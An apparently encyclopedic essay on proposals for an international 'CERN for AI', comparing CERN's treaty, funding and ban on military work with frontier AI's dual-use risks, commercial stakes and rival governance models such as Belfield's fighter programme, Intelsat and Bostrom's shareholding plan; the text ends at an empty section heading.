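# How CERN differs from frontier AI: the objections to a "CERN for AI"

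## What CERN is and what a "CERN for AI" would be

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed laboratory for artificial intelligence, backed with public money and usually run by several countries together, modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Scientists, company leaders and politicians have called for one since 2017. Most of them have in mind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a small number of companies now build. CERN appeals to them because governments that had recently been at war built something very expensive together and shared the results. Critics reply that CERN had an easier job because its research had little military or commercial value, no company was racing it, and running its machines gave no one power over anyone else. How much those differences matter depends on what CERN is and on which of several quite different institutions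 a speaker means by a "CERN for AI".

### The laboratory near Geneva

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, came out of the effort to rebuild European science after the Second World War. The physicist Niels Bohr and other leading scientists lobbied governments for a shared laboratory, as the London policy institute Chatham House recounts, and twelve countries agreed to found one. None of them could have built such a laboratory alone or rivalled the United States or the Soviet Union in physics, as Science Business's *The European Commission is playing with words* stresses. Their treaty took effect on 29 September 1954.

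That treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), gives CERN a narrow job. CERN builds and runs particle accelerators, which drive particles to very high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. It also helps researchers from different countries work together. The research must be "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", and the treaty rules out military work. CERN's best-known accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, took about a decade to design and build. Chatham House counts more than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories who contributed to it.

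CERN has 25 member states, which owe it a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026, according to its table of contributions. Associate members such as India and Brazil add about 44 million. Each state's share is based on its national income. Germany pays 20.4% of the members' total, the United Kingdom 15.1% and France 13.0%, while Estonia pays 0.17%, or roughly 2 million francs.

Each member state has one vote in CERN's Council, however much it contributes. The Council sets policy and approves the research programmes. The three largest contributors supply almost half the funds but hold three of the 25 votes. Ordinary questions need a simple majority of the states present and voting, the budget needs two-thirds of those voting, a new programme needs two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new state needs unanimity. A member can opt out of a programme, in which case it does not pay for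 it and generally cannot vote on it. The director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government.

CERN still exists to build and run accelerators. In May 2026 its Council asked management to prepare a decision on a larger one, which the Council hopes to make by 2028, according to *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) from Nikhef, the Dutch particle physics institute.

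### How the label spread

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a CERN for AI at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). He made the case that summer in a *New York Times* opinion piece, which Asharq Al-Awsat also ran. He argued that any one of the hard problems in AI would occupy a university laboratory for a lifetime, while Google and Facebook had the resources but used them on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He looked "with envy" at the physicists, with their thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. Part of his diagnosis now looks wrong, because corporate laboratories went on to build the frontier systems that later proposals raise concerns about. By October 2023, in *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, Marcus had changed the purpose of his proposal and was backing a CERN for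 AI safety.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has also changed how he uses the CERN comparison, but in the opposite direction. Early on, he called for a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research between countries. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work.) At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. He answered "I think so" and described an international CERN equivalent in which the best minds would "do the final steps" to AGI together, with philosophers, social scientists and economists involved. Building AGI jointly is very different from coordinating safety research. Robert Wright's newsletter, excerpted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), points out that this is easy to say when nobody expects the competitors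 to agree. Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use without the rest of the world, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

In Brussels the label gained a third purpose, European competitiveness. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, included the idea in her political guidelines of 18 July 2024. The Centre for Future Generations welcomed her including it in *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024). In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a partnership of researchers and companies to develop advanced AI and called it "akin to" CERN. Nebojša Nakićenović, deputy chair of the Commission's chief scientific advisers, welcomed the partnership in Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) as consistent with the group's advice to set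 up a "distributed institute". Others who want a European CERN for AI think a distributed one would defeat the purpose. The computer scientist Holger Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens called for a single research centre in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), and warned against diluting or repackaging the label.

The fullest plan for bringing the leading companies under one roof dates from December 2024. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a “CERN for AI”*, defined the project as many countries and companies pooling their resources in one civilian development effort, possibly spread over several sites, so that AI is designed "securely, safely, and in the global interest". Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expects such a project to become the leading developer over time. A small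 coalition would start it and admit more members as it went through four steps:

1. Design and build chips and data centres so secure that nobody can steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Whoever copies the weights has the system.
2. Pool safety research, with each company's experts attacking the others' models to find weaknesses, and agree on a plan for going further and on how much risk is tolerable.
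3. Combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to take AI well beyond human intelligence while keeping it aligned with human values.
4. Spread the benefits, through remote access to the strongest system and through weaker, "distilled" versions that others can run.

Brundage wants the companies to secure their methods for making AI more capable before they share them, because otherwise thieves would benefit. He gives two practical reasons for merging. The best security engineer and the best safety engineer in the world each help only one company today, and perhaps not the one with the most dangerous system. A project with a long lead would also have room to slow down, which closely matched competitors lack. Neither reason has to do with physics, and Brundage cites CERN when he discusses control, as proof that states can develop a technology in one place and still share the decisions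 about it. Shared control matters to him because he fears that a badly designed project would concentrate power.

He acknowledges that his definition leaves open which countries would join, what legal form the project would take, who would profit from its inventions, and whether governments would start afresh or build on the existing companies. "Different choices may lead to very different outcomes," he writes, and he is not sure he wants to keep using the term.

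### Three institutions under one name

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, reviewed 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". According to a comment on the forum LessWrong, the institute found four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint project to build frontier models. The comment, which its writer drafted with the AI model Claude, appears beneath a critical post, *A CERN for AI is a distraction, push for an IAEA instead*.

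Three of those are institutions clearly related to frontier AI, and the objections to a CERN for AI apply to them very differently.

In Brundage's version, the *merged frontier project*, leading companies and states pool their work and develop the most capable AI together. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear catastrophe* presents a stricter version, the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the world's only facility for advanced AI, with a legal ban on anyone else doing the high-risk work. Such a ban is not central to Brundage's plan. He wants the project to have a lead so long that nobody outside it could catch up by cutting corners, and he expects private companies to continue to exist.

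A *new public lab* would leave the companies as they are and build its own models alongside them. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, sets out an institutional blueprint for one and ties it explicitly to von der Leyen's call. The aim is AI "people can trust", developed in Europe. The think tank estimates that a world-class developer would cost €30–35 billion over three years, about a third of the EU's seven-year research fund, and proposes running it as a partnership of public and private bodies.

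The *safety research institute* studies and tests AI systems but does not try to build the most capable ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposed such an institute, called the "AI Safety Project", and compared it to CERN. It would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing resources and access to advanced models. Chatham House listed Marcus and Ian Hogarth, then chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, among the supporters of a CERN-like body for safety. Such an institute would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would have to get access to them from AI companies.

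ICAIN, a network launched by Switzerland, pools computing power, data and talent from partners around the world. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that it is also called a "CERN for AI". In one respect it resembles CERN more closely than the more ambitious plans do, because it exists to give researchers access to expensive equipment. It can support a public lab or a safety institute, but most of the objections to a "CERN for AI" do not apply to a network that only shares equipment, because it does not build or hold a frontier system.

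According to the same LessWrong reply, people mostly argue for a new lab or a safety centre, usually without distinguishing them, and almost nobody argues openly for a pause and a merger. This is one critic's impression, not a survey, and Hassabis came close to being a counterexample at Davos. But the impression fits the European record, where the new public lab is the version with money and political support.

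### When a difference counts

Everyone who says "CERN for AI" is making an argument from analogy, even if they don't spell it out. They infer that because an AI project would share some features with CERN, it would also share CERN's success. States paid for CERN, stayed in it, and got science that none of them could have got alone.

Proponents most often base the comparison on cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) groups CERN with the International Space Station and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor, as projects with fixed costs too high for any university and even for some countries. Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* argues that the best AI chips likewise cost too much for any single European country or company, so Europeans should pool their money as the physicists did.

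The comparison is only as good as the link between the feature the two projects share and CERN's success. If CERN worked both because its machines were expensive and because there was little in its results to fight over, a project that shares only the expense may go quite differently. Darryl Wright, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, a project for a 2023 course on AI governance, therefore asks what mechanism made CERN work and whether it could also work for AI. He warns that the parallel can give people a false sense that they already know how to build such an organisation.

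A difference that weakens a conclusion carried over from one case to another is a *disanalogy*. Critics can list differences between CERN and frontier AI all day, though, because any two things differ in endless ways. A difference counts against a proposal only if three conditions hold together:

1. The feature helped CERN succeed.
2. Frontier AI lacks that feature.
3. The version of the proposal under discussion depends on it.

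It is hard to be certain what helped CERN, since nobody can rerun the 1950s with one condition changed. The best available evidence is what the founders wrote into the treaty and what happened when people tried the model elsewhere. A version of the proposal does not depend on a missing feature if its designers can replace it with something else, and the objection then doesn't apply to that version. A difference that meets every condition shows that CERN's success is poor evidence for that version, but does not prove that the version would fail. Its supporters then need other reasons, which much of Brundage's case already relies on.

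The most obvious difference is that CERN studies particles, while an AI laboratory would study software. This does not weaken the case for a CERN for AI, because there is little sign that CERN worked because of its subject. Chatham House notes that the founders of organisations in molecular biology and astronomy drew on CERN's design for their own.

The single site is a less trivial difference. An accelerator has to stand somewhere, and having one large machine in one place plausibly helped hold CERN's members together. Computing power can be spread over many data centres. This difference doesn't affect Brundage's plan, which allows for several sites from the start, but it matters for Hoos and Irgens, who want one European centre partly for the benefits of a single location. They would have to show that something other than a machine can hold the centre together.

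Some differences favour a CERN for AI. Chatham House expects that an AI laboratory could add capacity much faster than physicists can build a collider, because chips and servers are modular.

The harmless example obscures a more serious difference. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole system, but no one can steal the Large Hadron Collider by copying files. This difference is unrelated to the fact that CERN studies particles, so critics need to state it and apply the test to it separately.

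## Military uses and secrecy

A rival could get hold of a frontier model without stealing it, if the laboratory that built the model followed CERN's example. CERN lets in scientists from states that are hostile to each other, and it publishes what they find. Critics of a CERN for AI argue that this openness depends on a condition that AI does not meet:

1. CERN can admit rivals and publish everything because its results give nobody a military advantage.
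2. Frontier AI does give a military advantage, because it is *dual-use*: useful for both civilian and military or harmful purposes.
3. A joint AI laboratory must therefore either exclude rivals and keep secrets, or spread dangerous capabilities.

A laboratory that excludes rivals and keeps secrets might still be worth having, but CERN's record would be a poor guide to how well it would work.

### How CERN keeps military work out

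Under one sentence of its treaty, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them "generally available". Another clause requires member states to help scientists and technical information move between countries, but lets a state withhold anything it thinks would harm its security if shared. This exception doesn't stop CERN from running an accelerator, which requires no one's secrets, but it would be a problem for a merged frontier AI project, since one purpose of the merger is to pool trade secrets.

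In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* by Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, describes how CERN applies its rule against military work. He once went with a CERN director-general to discuss working with a research group, and the talks ended after the group mentioned its work on military lasers. Another institute approached CERN about collaborating, but CERN dropped the idea when it discovered that the institute worked on ballistic missiles. CERN does collaborate with civilian groups at some institutes that also do military research, but only where a fence separates them from the military groups. Ellis admits that CERN can hardly check whether each of its roughly 12,000 outside researchers, from over 100 countries, keeps to the rule.

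Ellis thinks this strictness played a key role in letting CERN host teams from India and Pakistan, Israel and Palestine, and Iran and the United States. He was arguing against military research at DESY, a German laboratory, so he had a reason to stress the benefits. He also names none of the institutes in his stories. Still, CERN's managers were evidently willing to lose partners over the rule.

Doing research with no military use has not always protected CERN's international cooperation. Altmann and colleagues recount that after Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's Council decided not to renew its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes when they expired in 2024. It kept only restricted ties with an international institute in Dubna, Russia. The war led to these cuts even though particle physics had become no more dangerous, so cooperation would be even more vulnerable at a laboratory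 whose results have military uses.

### Belfield's alternative: a fighter programme

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) agrees that the machines for frontier AI, like CERN's, are expensive enough to share, but he sees a "serious disanalogy" in what they produce. CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor have no significant dual-use implications, and adversaries take part in all three. Frontier AI is "arguably a vital strategic asset", so he expects adversaries to find it much harder to build together. He also would not want them to try, because including an adversary would create an "unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft". He concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable.

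It is less clear how much risk membership would add. Belfield himself says that AI companies in 2024 probably could not keep out organised criminals, let alone a major state's spies, so China hardly needed to join a joint project to steal from them. His argument applies best to a project that is already secure against outsiders, because insiders would then be the easiest route for theft.

Belfield's preferred model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35. The United States leads it, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies including the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands share the costs. The partners fall into three tiers, which differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive, whether their companies can bid for subcontracts, and where they stand in the queue for aircraft. Belfield puts the initial research and development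 cost at $400 billion, which he finds comparable to the cost of a computing cluster that could train a model with thousands of times the computation used to train GPT-4. He also notes that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget, which would be a serious drawback in a field where private competitors would not wait.

An AI project on these lines would put its data centres in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and only consult its allies, because a vote could end in deadlock or go against the Americans. At CERN, the largest contributor has one vote, like every other member. The plan would keep CERN's practice of sharing costs and building one machine at a time, with a new funding decision before each.

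Belfield accepts that an excluded adversary might feel threatened. He suggests reassuring it with information about upcoming training runs, redacted test results and perhaps inspections, as in arms control. He also worries about the effects of secrecy at home. During the Cold War, secrecy helped produce false alarms such as the American "missile gap", because few people could check the facts.

### What an AI laboratory could publish

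CERN's collision data is a record of what came out when particles hit each other. If CERN publishes a set of it, a physicist in a rival state can download it, check CERN's analysis and perhaps notice something CERN missed. But the physicist still has no accelerator and can't use the data against anyone.

If an AI laboratory publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run, copy and retrain the model, perhaps to remove the limits that its makers built in. Brundage points out that nobody can undo such a release. CERN publishes the results it gets from its machine but keeps the machine, so the closest equivalent for an AI laboratory would be to keep the weights and publish what it learns with them.

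That compromise looked workable in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. Publishing had the usual scientific benefit of letting others check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone given the code for the HAWK attack could run it and see whether it recovered the keys.

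By December the findings were more serious and the companies were more guarded. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

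The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had reportedly wanted more than restraint in publishing. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a *New York Times* account relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. The account of the request rests on anonymous sources, but the companies have confirmed the discoveries, the consultation and the restrictions.

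The sensitive item in this episode was a piece of mathematics, a kind of result that CERN has to publish, and no weights leaked. If a laboratory with CERN's treaty had made the discovery, it would have been obliged to release it, and its director-general could not have taken instructions from the NSA. A director-general who wanted to warn governments privately would have had to either tell all the members, including rivals, or favour some of them. This is good evidence for the second premise, and it means that securing the weights does not by itself make a laboratory's results safe to share.

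Secrecy has limits here too, because the weaknesses had always existed, as the joint statement points out, and laboratories outside the United States could also find them. Keeping quiet mostly gives defenders time to move to newer encryption without these flaws, a move both companies plan to make by mid-2027. A joint laboratory could also delay publication until the danger had passed, but the delay would help only if every member kept the secret, so the laboratory would still have to decide which members to trust.

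### The reactor that CERN left out

CERN's harmlessness was less obvious in 1950 than the first premise suggests. As the historian John Krige explains in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004), high-energy physics was not yet a separate field from nuclear research, and talk of physics brought to mind reactors, bombs and state secrets. Krige describes CERN's founding as part of American foreign policy. In June 1950 the physicist Isidor Rabi, a member of the US delegation to a UNESCO conference in Florence, proposed that European countries pool their money for shared research centres. The State Department had authorised the proposal.

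Rabi's model was Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York that several universities ran together. Brookhaven was getting a large accelerator and a nuclear reactor, and many Europeans assumed that their own laboratory would have both too. Rabi insisted on leaving out the reactor. He expected that governments would put national interests and their private dealings with Washington first in anything connected with atomic power, and that the joint laboratory would then collapse.

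Krige (2005) notes in *CERN's Early History Revisited* that the French were promoting a reactor at the time. The reactor would also have kept West Germany out, because Allied law had banned Germans from building reactors. The Americans wanted German physicists back in European science, inside an organisation that limited them to non-military work.

CERN's European founders had reached a similar view, so the condition was not simply American. Kowarski, who took part, writes in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) that atomic energy made governments willing to spend but "invited security-mindedness and separatism". The scientists therefore looked for a "close but distinct neighbour" of uranium fission, far enough away to avoid the taboos and near enough that any success might help the national programmes. They chose high-energy physics, and the treaty later confined CERN's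 laboratories to it.

These accounts complicate the first premise. American officials expected to gain from CERN. Krige quotes the head of the US National Science Foundation crediting open research abroad with the discoveries behind radar and the atomic bomb, and adds that CERN could serve as a base for informal scientific intelligence. CERN's results had some military value, but it was remote, and every country could read the same papers. CERN's first members were also not active adversaries. UNESCO invited its Eastern European members to the founding talks in December 1951, and Kowarski records that none of them replied.

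This history counts against the view that great-power politics rules out any joint laboratory, because the leading power of the day helped create CERN for political reasons. But it strengthens the objection about military uses. CERN's founders believed that their laboratory could be open only if they first removed the part of the work that governments would fight over. An AI laboratory would need to be able to separate out such a part too.

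In physics the sensitive machine was the reactor, and Europe could pay for an accelerator without paying for a reactor. A frontier model is a general-purpose system, and the mathematical skill that makes it useful to scientists also helps it find flaws in encryption. OpenAI tried a partial separation in September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and planned a broad release, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers. This resembles the fences that Ellis describes, but it separates users of the same model and works only while OpenAI keeps the weights to itself.

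The merged frontier project therefore has nothing comparable to leave out, because the expensive thing its members would share is itself dangerous. A new public lab could try to stay below some level of capability, but that would conflict with the ambition to be world-class. The level would also be hard to set because, as Belfield notes, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

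A safety research institute comes closest to Kowarski's neighbour. It could develop ways of testing and understanding models that would be useful to every member's own developers, without having to build the most capable systems. The separation would still be imperfect. Testing whether a model can break encryption requires letting it try, and such tests left Anthropic and OpenAI with findings that they could not publish.

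### What Brundage would give up

Brundage's plan starts with protecting the weights from theft. He wants security at level 5, the top of a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, so that removing the weights would require a visible series of decisions involving many people. The weights would stay locked up, but the world could see how the project worked and who controlled it. He thinks excessive secrecy would weaken security and worsen the race between countries. If the partners did this well and openly, he sees "a serious possibility" that both the United States and China would take part. Belfield rules that out, and much of their disagreement is about whether such security could stop theft by a member's own people.

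Under this plan the laboratory would not publish its main product, and it would probably lose the open campus too. Belfield writes that staff at highly secure government sites may have to be citizens, accept intrusive vetting, ask permission to attend conferences abroad and work in windowless rooms without their own phones. It is hard to imagine CERN's thousands of visitors working like that. Brundage suggests that the NSA might regularly test the project's defences, and concedes that there is a fine line between such help and capture by the national security state. After the reported request in December, Chinese partners would have an obvious reason to think that the agency had crossed that line.

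Secure data centres don't stop people from leaving with ideas they remember. Brundage proposes dividing up the methods for training and running the models, so that a leaker or defector knows only part of them. This division gives up the free exchange between scientists that CERN exists to promote. He wants only a trial at first, because too much division could prevent outsiders from trusting the project. Dividing up the methods also conflicts with a later step in his plan, in which the partners combine trade secrets they had kept separate.

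Brundage is least sure about military uses. One option is to keep the project civilian, as CERN is, and negotiate separate arms control agreements for less advanced military AI. The other is to allow defensive military work and perhaps share the results around the world, so that no country gains an offensive advantage. Brundage acknowledges that this would be a major difference from CERN, which bans military work altogether. It would also require a workable line between defence and attack. Anthropic and OpenAI say they look for weaknesses in encryption to give defenders time to act, but American officials reportedly feared that China could use the same findings to break encryption.

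## Commercial value and the difficulty of getting companies and states to join

Even if a joint AI laboratory solved its security problems, it would still need members. CERN found members easily because joining cost a state only money, and no government or company had a profitable accelerator business to protect. Frontier AI is already a business, so critics conclude that states' willingness to share a collider is poor evidence that companies and states would share their best AI systems.

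### Why states shared a collider

Small accelerators cannot reach the energies of a large one, however many are built. Estonia's 2 million francs a year would fund very little particle physics at home, but at CERN it gives Estonian physicists a share in the Large Hadron Collider.

Companies had no reason to build a collider, because there is no market for particle collisions. Startups in CERN's venture programme raised 5.6 million francs in 2025, according to AlphaGalileo's *New study highlights CERN’s socio-economic contributions as a global research hub*. That is less than half a percent of what the member states pay in a year. The same study found one investment deal worth 2.4 billion francs, but such occasional windfalls go to a spin-off and its investors. To most companies, CERN is a customer. It tracks how much of its spending returns to each member state as contracts, and it met its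 target for the second year running, according to CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025*.

CERN's founding governments had economic motives. Hoos and Irgens recall that Europe's best scientists were leaving for the United States, and that governments saw nuclear physics as essential to recovery and independence. But the economic benefits would come later, through trained people and know-how, and no state had to take anything from its own industry to get them.

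Even a few chips are useful, whereas part of a collider is not, but this difference shrinks at the frontier. In *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' costed plan for a European laboratory, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues warn that chips training one model must exchange data at high speed, so spreading them across every member state would waste much of the money. They want at most five sites. A frontier training run is therefore still too big for a small country, which gives countries a reason to pool their resources. But companies already pay for such runs themselves, which they don't do for colliders like CERN's.

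### What the money would buy

Juijn and colleagues base their request for €30–35 billion on an estimated cost of €31.5 billion over three years. Chips would cost €13 billion, buildings and cooling €6.5 billion, the links between chips €5 billion, staff €4.5 billion, energy €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion. The money would buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", enough, they calculated in 2024, to make the laboratory competitive with the leading companies by 2026.

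Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta now forecast a combined $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The table converts francs and euros at $1.20 each, which is close enough for ratios of this size.

| | Amount | Dollars per year | Multiple of CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN members' contributions, 2026 | CHF 1.23 billion | 1.5 billion | 1 |
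| Proposed European laboratory | €30–35 billion over three years | 12–14 billion | 8–10 |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 720–740 billion | about 500 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' third-quarter spending at over $210 billion. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the whole European budget in about two and a half weeks, and of a year of CERN contributions in 16 hours. Their forecasts for 2026 totalled about $640 billion in January and rose during the year by about twice the European budget.

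A budget like CERN's would not be enough to compete at the frontier, and the 2024 plan's probably wouldn't be either, because the frontier has become more expensive to reach since then. The 500-fold difference is between CERN's budget and the combined spending of four companies, which spend separately and compete with each other. Much of what they build serves customers instead of training new models. CERN's contributions also go partly to running machines that earlier contributions paid for.

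The ratios also don't show that governments couldn't afford to take part. CERN estimates that its proposed next collider would cost around 15 billion francs, and the European AI plan would cost roughly twice that. Whether such a sum is enough depends on whether the laboratory is trying to match the companies or to do something they neglect.

### Intelsat, where members expected a profit

If commercial value is what separates AI from particle physics, an international project that sold something might be a better precedent than CERN. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer Intelsat as a model because they expect people to use AGI mainly for commerce. Intelsat was the organisation that built a global network of communications satellites.

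The United States first created COMSAT, a private company owned half by telecoms carriers and half by the public. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to set up Intelsat, which owned the satellite system. COMSAT managed it and hired other companies to build the technology. Members put in capital and paid for the service they used. In exchange, they received satellite links, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data.

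Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, which Intelsat first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra votes needed dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

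Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969. MacAskill and Hadshar stress that the United States could have gone ahead alone but chose not to. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and satellite coverage for developing countries, which the telephone company AT&T had little commercial reason to serve.

The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on timing. When Congress acted, AT&T had plans for a global satellite system but was not operating one, and the US government controlled all American rockets. AI companies already have products, customers and almost all the relevant chips. Forethought counts this as a difficulty and suggests that governments could overcome it by hiring expertise quickly. But expertise is probably the easier part, because governments founding an Intelsat for AI today would also have to buy out working businesses, force them to join or compete with them.

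Armed forces built their own satellite systems and left Intelsat the civilian business. That division is harder to make with a general-purpose AI model. The United States also depends on allies for AI as it didn't for satellites, since the best chips come from TSMC in Taiwan and the machines that make them come from ASML in the Netherlands. This dependence gives the United States more reason to strike a deal, but also gives the allies more reason to hold out for a better one.

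### Buying shares in the companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), proposes keeping the existing companies and letting individuals, funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, buy shares in one or more of those developing AGI, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate safety and promise not to seize the company.

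Bostrom bases his case on incentives. Under his proposal, executives and investors would keep their stakes, governments wouldn't have to find huge sums, and the necessary company law already exists. He argues that a "CERN for AGI" would offer the present owners less and take years to negotiate, and that it might not move as fast as a company. He grants that it could share the benefits more equally and might appeal more to rival powers.

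One objection is that the host government would have the most reason to break its promise just when the promise mattered. A company close to AGI would have enormous wealth and military importance, and Bostrom himself thinks it may be more vulnerable to nationalisation than a defence contractor. He suggests putting data centres abroad, or giving foreign governments cryptographic keys so that American data centres keep running only while enough of those governments consent. This might reassure investors. But a US government that let foreign governments switch off American data centres would share about as much control as a treaty might require, so the plan would lose much of its advantage of being easier to achieve. Without such protections, the US government could cancel foreign shareholders' claims on the profits.

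### Persuading the leaders to merge

Companies would give up the most under the merged frontier project, because they would have to share their trade secrets and control of their best systems. Investors are meanwhile waiting for the companies' spending to pay off, as *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) notes. The members that a merger needs most are also the hardest to recruit, because the leading company would lose the most by joining, while the one furthest behind would gain the most. The merger might also be illegal. Brundage suspects that governments would have to grant special permission, because competition law has no exception for safety.

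States have their own reasons not to join. The United States would be sharing its lead in AI, and Brundage acknowledges that some countries, such as the United States and China, have little or no trust in each other. He also foresees that a member with a secret AI project could use its votes to slow the joint project while its own catches up. One of his remedies is to let randomly chosen people make some decisions.

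Against this he sets several reasons for countries to join:

- They could reduce the threat from rivals' military AI and spend less on their own.
- They would get access to advanced AI that they might otherwise never have.
- They could win favour with other members by joining early.
- They would have a say in how the project runs and what it works on.

These reasons are strongest for countries without frontier companies. The United States already has the access and the influence, so only the first reason is likely to matter much to its government, and that reason depends on trust that the other side has really stopped.

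Brundage's main argument for why companies would join is self-protection. If governments see the industry as reckless, they may regulate it out of existence or nationalise it, and a joint project might be the most bearable alternative. This argument works only if companies believe the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason against regulation. Brundage also mentions new revenue, but his examples are chip makers, energy providers and builders, who would sell to the project without giving up a model. He adds that companies might join for prestige, or because people in them think it is right.

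Brundage's most practical idea is to start small. One company commits 1% of its computing power, a second matches it, the first goes to 3%, and so on. Contracts could take effect only once enough others had signed, so no company would have to commit alone. Companies can merge gradually like this because they can buy computing power in pieces, whereas physicists couldn't have built a collider this way. But the early steps risk little, since a company can take back 1% of its computers next month. It can't take back a trade secret once its competitors know it. Brundage also doesn't say how the project would sell its technology, which is probably the first thing a company's shareholders would ask.

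### Public laboratories and the problem of catching up

A new public lab avoids this problem, since no company has to join, but it could spend a great deal and still lag behind. Juijn and colleagues advise the EU not to try to beat the American companies at their own methods, because those companies have more experience, years of secret improvements and better infrastructure. They would instead divide the computing power among three to ten research programmes on neglected routes to trustworthy AI. The laboratory could still train large models, partly for their economic value. This second aim is more vulnerable, because the same plan describes a "winner-takes-most market" in which inferior models may find almost no users.

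In a 2026 comment on the blog Silicon Continent, one of the plan's co-authors reported having "definitely moved away from a publicly-funded effort to directly compete" at the frontier, while still thinking that Europe should build more computing capacity. This is one person's comment, and the other co-authors may disagree. But the change of view is consistent with the spending figures, and it does not weaken the case for the research programmes. The blog's writers favour deliberately staying several tiers behind the leaders, so that Europe keeps some choice of supplier. Another commenter replied that a government-funded competitor would more likely hurt Mistral, the French AI company, and then collapse.

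Hoos and Irgens make the opposite complaint, that the EU's plans are too little like CERN. The European Commission likens two initiatives to CERN: the AI Gigafactories, a series of supercomputers across Europe, and AI for Science, which is largely a set of calls for research grants. Hoos and Irgens see no resemblance in either. They want a treaty organisation with only public funding, independence from industry and the Commission, a scientist and a political delegate from each country, and a budget that is stable for decades. Researchers would spend time at its single site and then take home what they had learned.

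They are right that grants and scattered supercomputers don't amount to a CERN. Their design would suit long-term research that companies neglect and would help with Europe's loss of talent, but it would be much less suited to a race. CERN's members have spent several years consulting on their next collider and have not yet decided, while the four technology companies raised their spending plans by tens of billions of dollars within one year. Purely public funding would also exclude the private partners that Juijn and colleagues rely on to share the cost.

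### Safety research with borrowed models

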